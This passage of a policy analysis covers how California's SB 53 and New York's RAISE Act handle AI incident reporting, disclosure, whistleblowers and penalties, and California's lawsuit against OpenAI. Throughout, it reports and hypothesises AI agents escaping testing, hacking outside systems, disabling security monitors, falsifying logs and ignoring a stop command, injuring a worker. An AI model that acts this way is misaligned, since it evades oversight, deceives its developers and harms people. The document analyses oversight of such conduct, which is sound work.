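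None of this is law yet, and Governor-elect Becerra does not take office until January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

#### What an official would need to know

To use the power, an official would need to know which model was causing the danger, who was running it and where. Even this can be difficult to find out. After the Hugging Face attack, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, and in that time outside officials could not have known from public information which company to order to stop.

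The official would also need to know what depended on the model. A full shutdown might stop a dangerous agent but also disable software in hospitals that use the same model. Cutting off the agent's internet access or suspending one customer's account might be enough. To choose the least restrictive measure, the official would need reliable information about what each option would do, and the company would have much of that information. The report recommends that developers demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. This would help, especially if they also had to demonstrate partial shutdowns.

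An order to the developer would not work if thieves had copied the model's weights, because the developer can switch off only its own copy. The state would need to find the computers running the stolen copy, and they could be in another country.

SB 53's reports would rarely supply this information in time, and even the recommended 48-hour deadline could be too slow when agents can attack a company within hours. The 24-hour warning of imminent danger is faster, but Cal OES may not find out about it if the developer calls a local police department instead. Requiring developers to copy that warning to Cal OES would be a simple improvement, whether or not the shutdown proposal is adopted.

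Independent testers could provide better information. The November report recommends that the state license independent verification organizations, give them enough access to test models continually, and require them to send regulators unredacted findings. California has already enacted part of the groundwork in SB 813, which creates a framework for these organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The governor has ordered agencies to speed up work on both.

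But testers have their own reasons to be cautious. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An auditor would feel that pressure more strongly if a finding could shut down a client's main product. The report suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would remove much of the problem.

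Cal OES would also need the legal power to require evidence when it investigates after a shutdown. Under SB 53, a developer could refuse to hand over its logs even after the state had shut down its model. Legislators who want an investigation to follow every shutdown order should give Cal OES that power.

### Whether an emergency agency is the right place

Critics can reasonably object that Cal OES, an agency built around fires, floods and earthquakes, is an odd choice to judge whether a model has deceived its developer. The two proposed posts do little to answer that objection, and the agency's brief public statements on the Hugging Face attack gave little evidence of expertise on the deception test.

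Cal OES's record on another technical project also gives critics some support. The agency expected to finish a digital replacement for the state's 911 system by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million on it since 2019. In the Senate agenda, budget staff wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates "did not mention or understated significant challenges". Building a telephone network is very different from reviewing incident reports, so this record is weak evidence about the agency's ability to understand AI. It is more relevant to whether legislators should expect the agency to volunteer bad news about its own programmes.

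The case for Cal OES is that someone must connect the people who understand the model with those who run the power grid, hospitals and police, a role the agency already plays in other emergencies. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced a cyber-defence programme for state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Caroline Thomas Jacobs, the director of Cal OES, said the programme would help the agency and its partners detect threats sooner and share information more efficiently.

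Cal OES also has some experience with AI. The Governor of California (2024) announced in September that it was working with frontier model companies to analyze energy infrastructure. California's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires the agency, as appropriate, to analyze threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. This work should help officials judge what would happen if an AI agent attacked a power station, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a false log entry was a deception or a mistake.

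Different people can do the two jobs. Cal OES could coordinate the response and get technical advice from specialists elsewhere, as emergency managers do when they consult seismologists. The DFS office could do the same, since a financial regulator has no more natural expertise in AI than an emergency agency. California's law makes this harder than it should be, because SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to other government bodies but does not expressly let it send them to an outside laboratory or a group such as METR. Unless Cal OES hires such experts as staff or consultants, it may have to ask for their advice without showing them the report.

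## What the public will be told

The public will not see the incident reports that developers file in California or New York. Both laws exempt those reports, and developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally, from public-records requests. Each state must instead produce an anonymized report every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

SB 53's findings state a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks" and describe public-facing information sharing as a key way to increase transparency. Developers' published frameworks and transparency reports serve that aim, but incident reporting contributes little to it.

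### What is closed

California's Public Records Act requires state agencies to release documents to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports. The state constitution requires legislators to justify new limits on access, so the Legislature added a finding that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

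This is a good reason to withhold a report about an unfixed software flaw. But the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers a report about a broken wrist two years after the laboratory disconnected the equipment, when the reason is a poor one.

Cal OES could probably publish an incident report with the sensitive parts removed, as long as it followed other laws on trade secrets. Exemptions in the Public Records Act generally allow an agency to withhold a document but don't forbid it to release one, so CalMatters (2025) slightly overstated the restriction when it reported that Cal OES cannot provide the contents of incident reports in response to records requests. Still, Cal OES has little reason to publish them, because it invites companies to file "confidentially" through its portal, and an agency that gives an exempt document to one member of the public usually can't refuse the next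 person who asks. The risk summaries have stronger protection, since SB 53 separately requires Cal OES to restrict access to them.

SB 53 exempts the reports themselves from disclosure, but not every document about them. A journalist could ask for a log showing how many reports Cal OES has received, or for any internal guidance on the deception test. Cal OES might withhold these under one of the Public Records Act's general exemptions, but it could not rely on SB 53's exemption. Even a count of the reports would be useful, since Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that nobody knew whether companies were complying.

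The RAISE Act exempts incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law (Article 6 of the Public Officers Law), the state's equivalent of the Public Records Act. It also exempts any report that the DFS office passes to another government body, so a requester could not get a copy by asking the police. California has no separate clause on copies, but its exemption covers the report itself, so it probably still applies after Cal OES sends the report elsewhere.

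The RAISE Act appears to contain a drafting mistake in its disclosure exemption for risk summaries. In the text published by the New York State Senate, developers must file the summaries under section 1422, but the exemption refers to reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, which covers published frameworks and transparency reports. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance, cites the same section in its account of the act. A requester could argue that the summaries are therefore open to the public. A court would probably reject the argument, because the exemption would otherwise cover almost nothing, and the Freedom of Information Law has its own exemption for trade secrets. Legislators could remove the doubt by changing the reference to section 1422.

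### California's annual summary

Cal OES must produce "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed since its previous summary. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that federal or state law prohibits it from disclosing. It then sends the summary to the legislature and the governor.

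The wording of SB 53 suggests that Cal OES can publish its first summary later in 2027, rather than on 1 January. The law requires Cal OES to produce summaries "beginning January 1, 2027", but requires the Department of Technology to deliver its recommendations on definitions "on or before" that date.

Cal OES groups incidents in its summaries by when it reviewed them, which could delay publication of some for a long time. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 20 December 2026 and reports it on the last permitted day, 4 January 2027. If Cal OES finishes its first summary before it reviews the report, the incident belongs in the 2028 summary, and the public might first hear of it more than a year after it happened.

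SB 53 doesn't require the summary to cover everything submitted through the portal. Cal OES can omit reports submitted by members of the public if it chose not to review them. It also doesn't have to mention the internal-use risk summaries or say how many companies filed one. If a company reports an event out of caution and Cal OES concludes that it was not a critical safety incident, the law is unclear about whether the summary must include it.

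Readers may also be unable to tell what Cal OES has removed. When a developer redacts a framework or transparency report, SB 53 requires it to describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. Cal OES has no such duty, but it could easily do the same, for example by stating that it had left out details of one incident for cybersecurity reasons.

#### Whether Cal OES has to post it

The public should be able to read the summary on Cal OES's website. SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to post it there, but it does require Cal OES to send it to the legislature "pursuant to Section 9795". California *Government Code section 9795* requires a state agency that submits a report to the legislature to post it on the agency's own website as well.

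This cross-reference also has a small flaw. The clause on the annual summary is in the Business and Professions Code and doesn't name the Government Code. However, the clauses on the Department of Technology's recommendations and the Attorney General's whistleblower report cite "Section 9795 of the Government Code", which covers reports to the legislature, so there is little doubt that legislators meant the same section here.

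Other departments treat posting as compulsory. DHCS's *Reports to the Legislature 2019*, a web page from the state's health care department, states that the law requires such reports to be available on the department's website. The public can also check whether a report is late. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal office, must keep a public list of the reports that agencies owe, with the due date and filing date of each. The California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2025) directs readers to a public website for reports filed under section 9795.

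Section 9795 also requires Cal OES to send every member of the legislature a summary of no more than one page. With only a few incidents to describe, the agency may fit nearly everything it has to report on that page.

### New York's annual report

The RAISE Act requires four kinds of content in the DFS office's annual report:

- anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed;
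- any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models;
- any changes to the act that it recommends;
- any developments relevant to the act's purposes.

The second item gives New York much more room than California to write something useful. The office could explain how it interprets "loss of control", discuss incidents that companies have already made public, or report how many companies filed risk summaries. SB 53 does not forbid Cal OES from doing the same, but only New York's law directs an office to look beyond the incidents it reviewed. Both states have the same exclusions for trade secrets and security.

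New York's annual report goes to the governor, the majority and minority leadership of both houses, and the chair and ranking member of two technology committees. The RAISE Act does not require the office to post the report and, unlike California's law, does not cross-reference a law that does. The act's exemption from the Freedom of Information Law covers what developers file and what the office passes on to other government bodies, but not the annual report. Someone could therefore request a copy if the office did not publish it.

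### Two incidents among six companies

Removing names from a report doesn't anonymize it well when there are only about six companies instead of hundreds, especially since New York will publish the names of the large ones.

Suppose SB 53 covers six companies, A to F, and Cal OES reviews two incidents in a year. In July, company A's agents falsified their logs during an attack that newspapers covered, and A reported it under the deception test. In November, an agent built on company D's model ignored a stop command and broke a technician's wrist. D reported the injury as a loss of control, but the press did not find out.

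If Cal OES publishes only the total, readers who assume that one of the two incidents was A's will conclude that there was one other. They won't know which company was involved, so if each is equally likely, the chance that it was D is one in six. They could also be wrong about A, because if A decided that its attack was not reportable, the total would refer to two incidents the public knew nothing about.

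A breakdown by type would show one case of deception and one loss of control. Readers would match the deception case to company A and learn from the other that a model had killed or injured someone. If D is one of only two companies among the six that supply models that run physical equipment, the chance that it was responsible rises from one in six to one in two. The breakdown would also suggest that A had treated its attack as reportable under the deception test. Legislators and other developers would find this valuable because the test's meaning is so uncertain.

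A monthly breakdown would instead show readers one incident in July and one in November. They would connect July with A, then look for anything unusual in November, such as a company suddenly withdrawing a model. If D had done so, they would suspect D. But if company E had withdrawn a model that month because of a billing fault, they might wrongly suspect E, so anonymity can harm companies that had no incident.

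Publishing both breakdowns together would reveal the most. A journalist who knew that a frontier model had injured someone in November could search for lawsuits and workplace accident records from that month and might well identify the laboratory.

| What Cal OES publishes | What a reader can infer about the second incident | What the public loses if Cal OES withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Total of two | It probably exists, and any of the six companies could be responsible | Any sense of whether companies use the channel |
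| Breakdown by type | A model escaped control and someone was hurt | Which dangers are occurring and which legal tests produce reports |
| Breakdown by month | It happened in November, which may point to D or wrongly to E | Whether incidents are becoming more frequent |
| Type for each month | Enough to start looking for the injured person | How each kind of incident changes over time |

Health agencies have long dealt with a similar problem. The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, prohibits publishing patient counts from one to ten. Under that rule, Cal OES could not publish even the total of two.

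Hiding only some of the numbers may not work. Suppose Cal OES published the total of two and the zeros for the weights test and the catastrophic-harm test, but hid the other two figures because they were small. Readers would know that each hidden figure was one, because neither could be zero and together they had to equal two. To prevent this, Cal OES would have to hide the zeros as well, which would leave no breakdown.

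But the reason for hiding small numbers is weaker here. A company whose model has injured someone has a weaker claim to privacy than the patients Medicare's rule protects, though the injured person may also want privacy. SB 53 does not define "anonymized". If it meant that no informed reader could work out which company was involved, Cal OES could say almost nothing in most years, and legislators are unlikely to have required an annual summary that says so little. A more sensible reading is that Cal OES must remove names and other details that directly identify a company, even if a determined reader could still make a good guess.

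On that reading, Cal OES should publish the total and the breakdown by type but leave out the months. It could recover some of the lost information by stating whether each developer met the 15-day deadline. After several years it could also publish a combined breakdown with larger numbers, but this would come too late to warn anyone about a new kind of incident.

### What a zero would mean

Cal OES might well report that it reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026. Its official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack was below the threshold, and the other known break-ins seem even less likely to qualify. Mission Local quoted Bauer-Kahan as saying it was "no secret" that none of the companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. By her account, legislators enacted a reporting duty that they did not expect to apply to anyone right away.

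A zero could mean that no model did anything dangerous, or that models did dangerous things that fell outside the definition. It could also mean that a developer did not report a qualifying incident because it missed the event, interpreted the law narrowly or chose to stay silent.

The first explanation is already implausible for 2026, because models repeatedly broke into outside systems that year. A count of zero would therefore mainly leave the public to choose between the second and third explanations, and they could not tell from the number alone which is right.

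The number would be weak evidence even if companies reported fairly often. If three qualifying incidents happened in a year and each independently had an even chance of reaching Cal OES, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none did. A year without reports would therefore not be enough to conclude that there had been no incidents, unless officials had other reasons to trust the companies' reporting.

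Administrative delays could also produce a zero, for example if Cal OES received a report in December and had not yet reviewed it. Less plausibly, Cal OES might have decided that it could not mention an incident at all without compromising security.

Cal OES could make a zero much more informative by publishing some figures beside it:

- the number of incident reports it received from developers, including any still under review;
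- the number of events that developers reported and Cal OES judged not to qualify;
- the number of reports from the public, and how many it reviewed;
- the number of companies that filed internal-use risk summaries.

The public would learn very little about any company from these counts. Legislators would know to ask why if 15 members of the public had reported incidents and no developer had. If six companies had filed risk summaries and none had reported an incident, the more likely explanation would seem to be a narrow definition of an incident, not general disregard for the law.

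Cal OES could also discuss publicly known incidents. For example, it could explain in a paragraph, using only public facts, which part of the deception test the Hugging Face attack did not meet. Developers and the public would learn more from that than from the total. Ziosi and co-authors hope that California's experience will supply "real-world evidence" for federal policy, but a zero with no explanation would supply almost none.

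### Two California systems that publish more

KQED contrasted the lack of a public disclosure rule for AI incidents with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches. California has also published company-by-company reports of autonomous vehicle crashes for more than a decade. Both systems name the company and describe individual events.

#### Autonomous-vehicle collisions

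California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles, which took effect in 2014, gave companies 10 days to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage, however minor. The Department of Motor Vehicles removes personal details and posts the reports on its website under the company's name. Each report is a standard form that gives the time and place, the vehicles involved, the weather, any injuries, whether the car was driving itself, and a short account of what happened.

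The forms have been good enough for research. *Examining Accident Reports Involving Autonomous Vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) studied those filed between September 2014 and March 2017 and found that rear-end collisions were the most common kind, typically with a human driver running into the autonomous car. This suggested that people did not expect the cars to brake or hesitate when they did, which a yearly total could not have shown. Testing companies also had to report the miles they drove, so researchers could estimate how often collisions happened per mile.

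The system has weaknesses. Companies write the accounts themselves, so they can omit important facts. After a car run by the robotaxi operator Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. The rules were also written for testing, so they fit less well once companies began running commercial services. Raw counts can also mislead, because a company that drives ten times as far will probably have more collisions even if its cars are safer.

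Publishing the forms has not forced companies to reveal their technology, and the facts of a crash have been fairly easy to separate from the engineering of the car. In 2022 Waymo, another robotaxi company, won a court order that kept parts of its permit application secret, while its collision reports remained public.

#### Data breaches

A business that has to notify more than 500 Californians about a breach of their personal data must also send the Attorney General a sample of the notice. The Attorney General posts the samples in a searchable public list, with the organization's name, the date of the breach if known and the date of the report. Since the start of 2026, businesses have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected, and another 15 days to send the sample to the Attorney General, so a breach can take about six weeks to appear on the list. A business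 can take longer if the police need it to, or if it is still establishing the extent of the breach and restoring its systems.

The notices follow a fixed set of headings, including what happened, what information was involved and what the business is doing about it. Unlike SB 53, the breach law expressly bars the state from withholding the sample notice under the Public Records Act's exemption for investigative files.

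The Attorney General's office has used the notices to look for patterns. Its *California Data Breach Report* (2016) covered 657 breaches from 2012 to 2015, which affected more than 49 million records. Hacking and malware accounted for more than half of the breaches and about 90 percent of the records. The office used this evidence to recommend a minimum set of security controls for every organization that holds personal data.

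However, the public breach list would be a poor guide to AI break-ins, even when the victim was a California company. It does not show how many people each breach affected, and it omits small breaches and attacks that disrupt a business without exposing personal data. The notices also tend to be vague about causes, since a company's lawyers know that customers may sue.

### Which features could carry over

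| | Cal OES annual summary | Collision reports | Breach list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Describes each event | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Company's deadline | 15 days | 10 days under the 2014 rules | Usually up to 45 days |
| Public learns about an event | Up to a year later, or more | Possibly within weeks | Usually within about two months |
| Main limitation | Very few incidents | Companies write the accounts | Vague about causes and scale |

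Both systems publish events that people outside the company already know about. A crash happens on a public street, and a breach notice goes to hundreds of customers before the state posts a copy, so publication reveals little that was secret. Outsiders also know about some AI incidents. The technician with a broken wrist knows what happened to her, and Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it. But when a coding agent deceives its developer inside the company's own network, there may be no outside witness.

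The state could publish the developer's name and a short description if an incident injures someone or harms another organization, and only the description if nobody but the developer knows about it. Aviation has a similar division. Crash investigators publish reports that name the airline, while pilots and controllers can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details before releasing the reports.

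Naming the companies in the first group would also remove the small-numbers problem there, because Cal OES would no longer have to withhold the figures to protect the companies' identities.

The entries could be very short. For the broken wrist, it would be enough to publish the developer's name, the date and the injury, and to say that an agent had ignored a stop command and whether the danger was over. None of this looks like a trade secret. For the falsified log, Cal OES could state that an agent had switched off a security monitor during internal work and recorded that the monitor was still running. It should leave out which monitor it was and how the agent switched it off, because an attacker or another model could use those details.

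Security is a better reason for delay than for permanent secrecy. The breach law lets a business wait if the police need time, and an AI rule could similarly let the state withhold a description until the developer has fixed the flaw. The delay should expire after a set period unless an official renews it. Otherwise, the delay could easily become indefinite.

The strongest objection to publicity is that it may make companies less willing to report, since it gives them another reason to decide that a doubtful case does not qualify. This is a serious problem for the deception test, so anonymity makes more sense there. It matters less for injuries, where the facts are easier to establish and the victim can speak to the press anyway.

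California would probably need new legislation to adopt a list that named companies, because SB 53 requires the annual summary to be anonymized and gives Cal OES no power to make rules about publication. New York may not need new legislation, because the DFS office's power to consider additional requirements covers publication as well as reporting. The office could try to write a rule requiring developers to publish a short notice of their own. A developer might challenge the rule by arguing that the act keeps incident reports confidential. The office could answer that the exemption only limits what people can obtain from the government, and that a company's public notice is a separate document.

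## How the states can detect and punish a failure to report

A developer that fails to report an incident usually holds the only evidence of it. In the earlier example, a coding agent switched off a security monitor and falsified the log. The log, the monitor and everyone who has seen them are inside the company.

To win a penalty, California's Attorney General would have to find out about the event, obtain the records, show that the event met one of SB 53's four tests, and show that the developer did not report it within 15 days of discovering it. People outside the company can sometimes help with the first step. The other steps nearly always require the company's own records, or someone who has read them.

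### Employees in California

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for taking certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure.

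The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The second ground fits a failure to report. A safety engineer who thinks the falsified log met the deception test can tell the Attorney General even if the company's lawyers disagree. If a court later agrees with the lawyers, she is still protected as long as her belief was reasonable.

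The software engineer who first noticed the false entry may not be a covered employee, because his job is to write software. But section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code generally protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. He could safely report that his employer had unlawfully failed to report the event. He would have less protection if he thought the event was dangerous but fell outside the reporting duty, as most of the 2026 break-ins probably did. SB 53's rules do not cover contractors and outside testers, because they are not employees.

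If a company fires a covered employee, she has to show that her disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. They must update the person who made a disclosure every month and share disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any who are accused. The channel could also help the Attorney General. If an employee used it to describe the falsified log on 1 March, the company would struggle to claim that it discovered the incident in June.

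An employee who knows about an incident may not know whether the company reported it, because reports are confidential and a small legal team may handle them. The Attorney General can find out by asking Cal OES, which may send him incident reports. He may also send employees' disclosures to Cal OES. But SB 53 doesn't require either office to compare employees' disclosures with companies' reports, so the two offices would need to agree to do it.

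#### The Attorney General's annual summary

Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the disclosures he has reviewed from covered employees, with the information anonymized and aggregated. He must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, as well as the trade secrets and security details that Cal OES must leave out of its own summary.

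Legislators will learn most by reading the two summaries together. If the Attorney General counted four employee disclosures in a year when Cal OES counted no incidents, legislators would have good reason to ask what the employees had described. The figures alone would not prove that a company had hidden something. All four employees might have described the same event, or complained about a safety framework instead of an incident.

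The summary could also miss relevant tips. It covers only disclosures under SB 53's whistleblower rules, so a warning from the software engineer under the older law might not appear. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to review the disclosures he receives. He may also have to keep the details vague, because a company with a dozen safety staff could guess from a one-line description who had spoken.

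### Employees in New York

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so employees in New York depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. This general law protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct that they reasonably believe violates a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A report of such a danger is protected even if the conduct breaks no law and has no link to a catastrophic risk. Section 740 also covers former employees and many independent contractors, so in that respect it is broader than SB 53.

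Its main disadvantage is that an employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases in which the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. An engineer who wanted to tell the DFS office about the falsified log would have to decide whether an exception applied, probably without a lawyer. New York also does not require developers to run an anonymous internal channel, or the Attorney General to publish a summary of AI whistleblowers' disclosures.

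### Victims, researchers and the public

A victim may learn of an incident before the developer does. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI could hardly have reported the attack before then, and it might have taken much longer to notice if Hugging Face had not told it.

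Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to investigate. It reconstructed the agents' actions, found the two flaws in its software that they had used and identified the five data sets they had opened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But this evidence covered only what the agents did after they left OpenAI's systems. A victim can show that an attack happened and how much damage it did, which matters for the catastrophic-harm test, but generally cannot show that a model deceived its own developer.

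Victims can help the states more when the harm is a physical injury. The technician with the broken wrist knows that the robot arm kept moving after she sent a stop command, although she may not know which company's model was controlling it.

According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies have often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Researchers can find traces that agents leave on public websites, but they can't see a falsified log on a private network unless the company gives them access. OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine.

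Anyone else can send a tip through Cal OES's public portal, though Cal OES need not review it.

### Auditors and verifiers

An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could compare the incidents listed there with the reports the developer has filed. Two new California laws might eventually make such checks common. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

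Despite that headline, the article describes a framework for audits, not a requirement that every frontier developer commission one. A company that wanted to hide an incident could decline an audit, or agree to one that covers its safety framework but not its incident logs. An auditor might also sign a confidentiality agreement, and SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts protects only covered employees. The state would therefore need to require auditors to tell it about any incident that a developer should have reported. The November 2026 proposal to have verifiers send unredacted findings to regulators would partly do this.

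Timing is another limitation. An auditor who visits once a year might find the falsified log ten months after the event, when the state could still impose a penalty but it would be much too late for a warning.

### Subpoenas

California's Attorney General can demand documents and answers with an investigative subpoena, under general powers that long predate SB 53. If a company refuses, he can ask a court to order it to comply. This is the most direct way to get information from an unwilling company, but he first needs some reason to suspect a violation.

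The Hugging Face attack gave Attorney General Rob Bonta a reason to investigate. He announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information.

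Bonta gives a very different account of what followed. He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI supplied only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described selected incidents in general terms. His office also said the company had not answered the office's "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. The complaint gives only one side of the dispute, and companies often redact documents for legitimate reasons.

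During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. By the time he sued, it had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's account of the filing. If those 27 are among the 80, more than 50 were unknown to the public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the higher figure exceeds the number outside researchers had found independently.

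The gap does not show that OpenAI broke SB 53. The act does not require a developer to tell the public about incidents, and it requires a report to Cal OES about a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents were not 80 successful cyberattacks. In some of them, an agent may have used the internet during a test when it should not have.

Some of the undisclosed incidents might still meet the deception test. Bonta would need the logs and the results of OpenAI's investigations to find out, but he alleges that the company has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. The number of incidents justifies further questions but doesn't show whether OpenAI had to report any of them.

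### The penalties

Both states penalize large frontier developers for the same four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not following their own safety framework.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
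| Who can be fined for not reporting | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

These penalties are maximums, and in California the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a court would presumably penalize a concealed death much more heavily than a report filed five days late. Competitors and injured people cannot sue for the SB 53 penalty, though an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence or under another law.

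If a large frontier developer hid three qualifying incidents from both states, California could seek up to $3 million. New York could seek up to $7 million if the second and third failures each counted as later violations. If New York discovered all three at once, the company might argue that none was a later violation, because no court had yet found a first one.

Even the full $10 million would be 2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company in this category. The expected fine is lower still, because the state may never discover the incident. If a company thinks California has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a single unreported incident, its expected fine is at most $100,000. The company might reasonably worry more about the lawsuits, lost customers and political attention that an honest report could bring. Raising the chance of discovery from 10 to 30 percent would increase the expected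 fine about as much as tripling the fine would, and it would also give officials information about the incident.

#### Developers that must report but cannot be fined

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents in both states but faces no civil penalty under either act for failing to. This group could include a start-up that has almost no revenue but has raised billions of dollars and spent much of it on a model above the computing threshold. Such companies are hard to identify with confidence because developers rarely publish their computing totals and New York's public list will include only large developers.

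The revenue test uses the preceding year's figures, so a fast-growing company can also escape the penalty temporarily. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 could conceal an incident that October and face no SB 53 penalty for missing the reporting deadline.

California's Attorney General might be able to use the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, and he could argue that breaking SB 53's reporting rule is one. He could also cite SB 53's statement that its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. The developer would answer that legislators deliberately limited the penalties to larger companies. Even if the state won, the court could impose a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation, though it could also order the developer to report in future.

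#### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The ban applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones can be fined. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks.

Silence alone is not a statement, so a developer that says nothing about the falsified log has probably broken only the reporting rule, if the event qualified as a reportable incident. It would face greater liability if it announced that its monitoring had worked without interruption all year. It could also break the rule against false or misleading statements by filing a report that mentioned the disabled monitor but omitted the false log entry, because the omission might make the rest of the report misleading.

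This rule could be easier to enforce than the reporting duty. California's Attorney General would have to prove that the statement concerned catastrophic risk and was materially false or misleading, but not that a critical safety incident had occurred. The RAISE Act's similar rule gives New York's Attorney General the same alternative.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and misled the public about its safeguards.

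The suit does not include a separate claim under SB 53. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53. The state could still use an SB 53 violation to help argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully, but the complaint's opening allegations do not include a failure to report to Cal OES. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the unfair-competition claim as based on misleading statements and agents' unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

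#### Why Bonta used older laws

Bonta has not publicly explained the choice. One likely reason is that the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, lets him argue that OpenAI misled people about its testing without having to show that the Hugging Face attack met the deception test or came close to a catastrophe. A Cal OES official has already said publicly that the attack was below SB 53's threshold, and OpenAI would quote him if Bonta had to show otherwise.

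The older laws also offer more remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, remove the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the practices he challenges. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

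A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed a limited number of organizations, and that a possible future attack on a hospital is not a present nuisance. It could also argue that the public benefits when developers learn what their models can do before releasing them.

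Some of the allegations overlap with SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, and he cites OpenAI's report that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles the invented example of a falsified log, and it concerns internal use rather than an evaluation. Bonta would still have to show that an agent had actually deceived OpenAI and that the deception test's condition on risk was met.

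SB 53's rule on safety frameworks might be a better fit. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that links to the complaint. If the Preparedness Framework serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, Bonta could seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow it, without having to prove that any incident was reportable.

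#### OpenAI's reply

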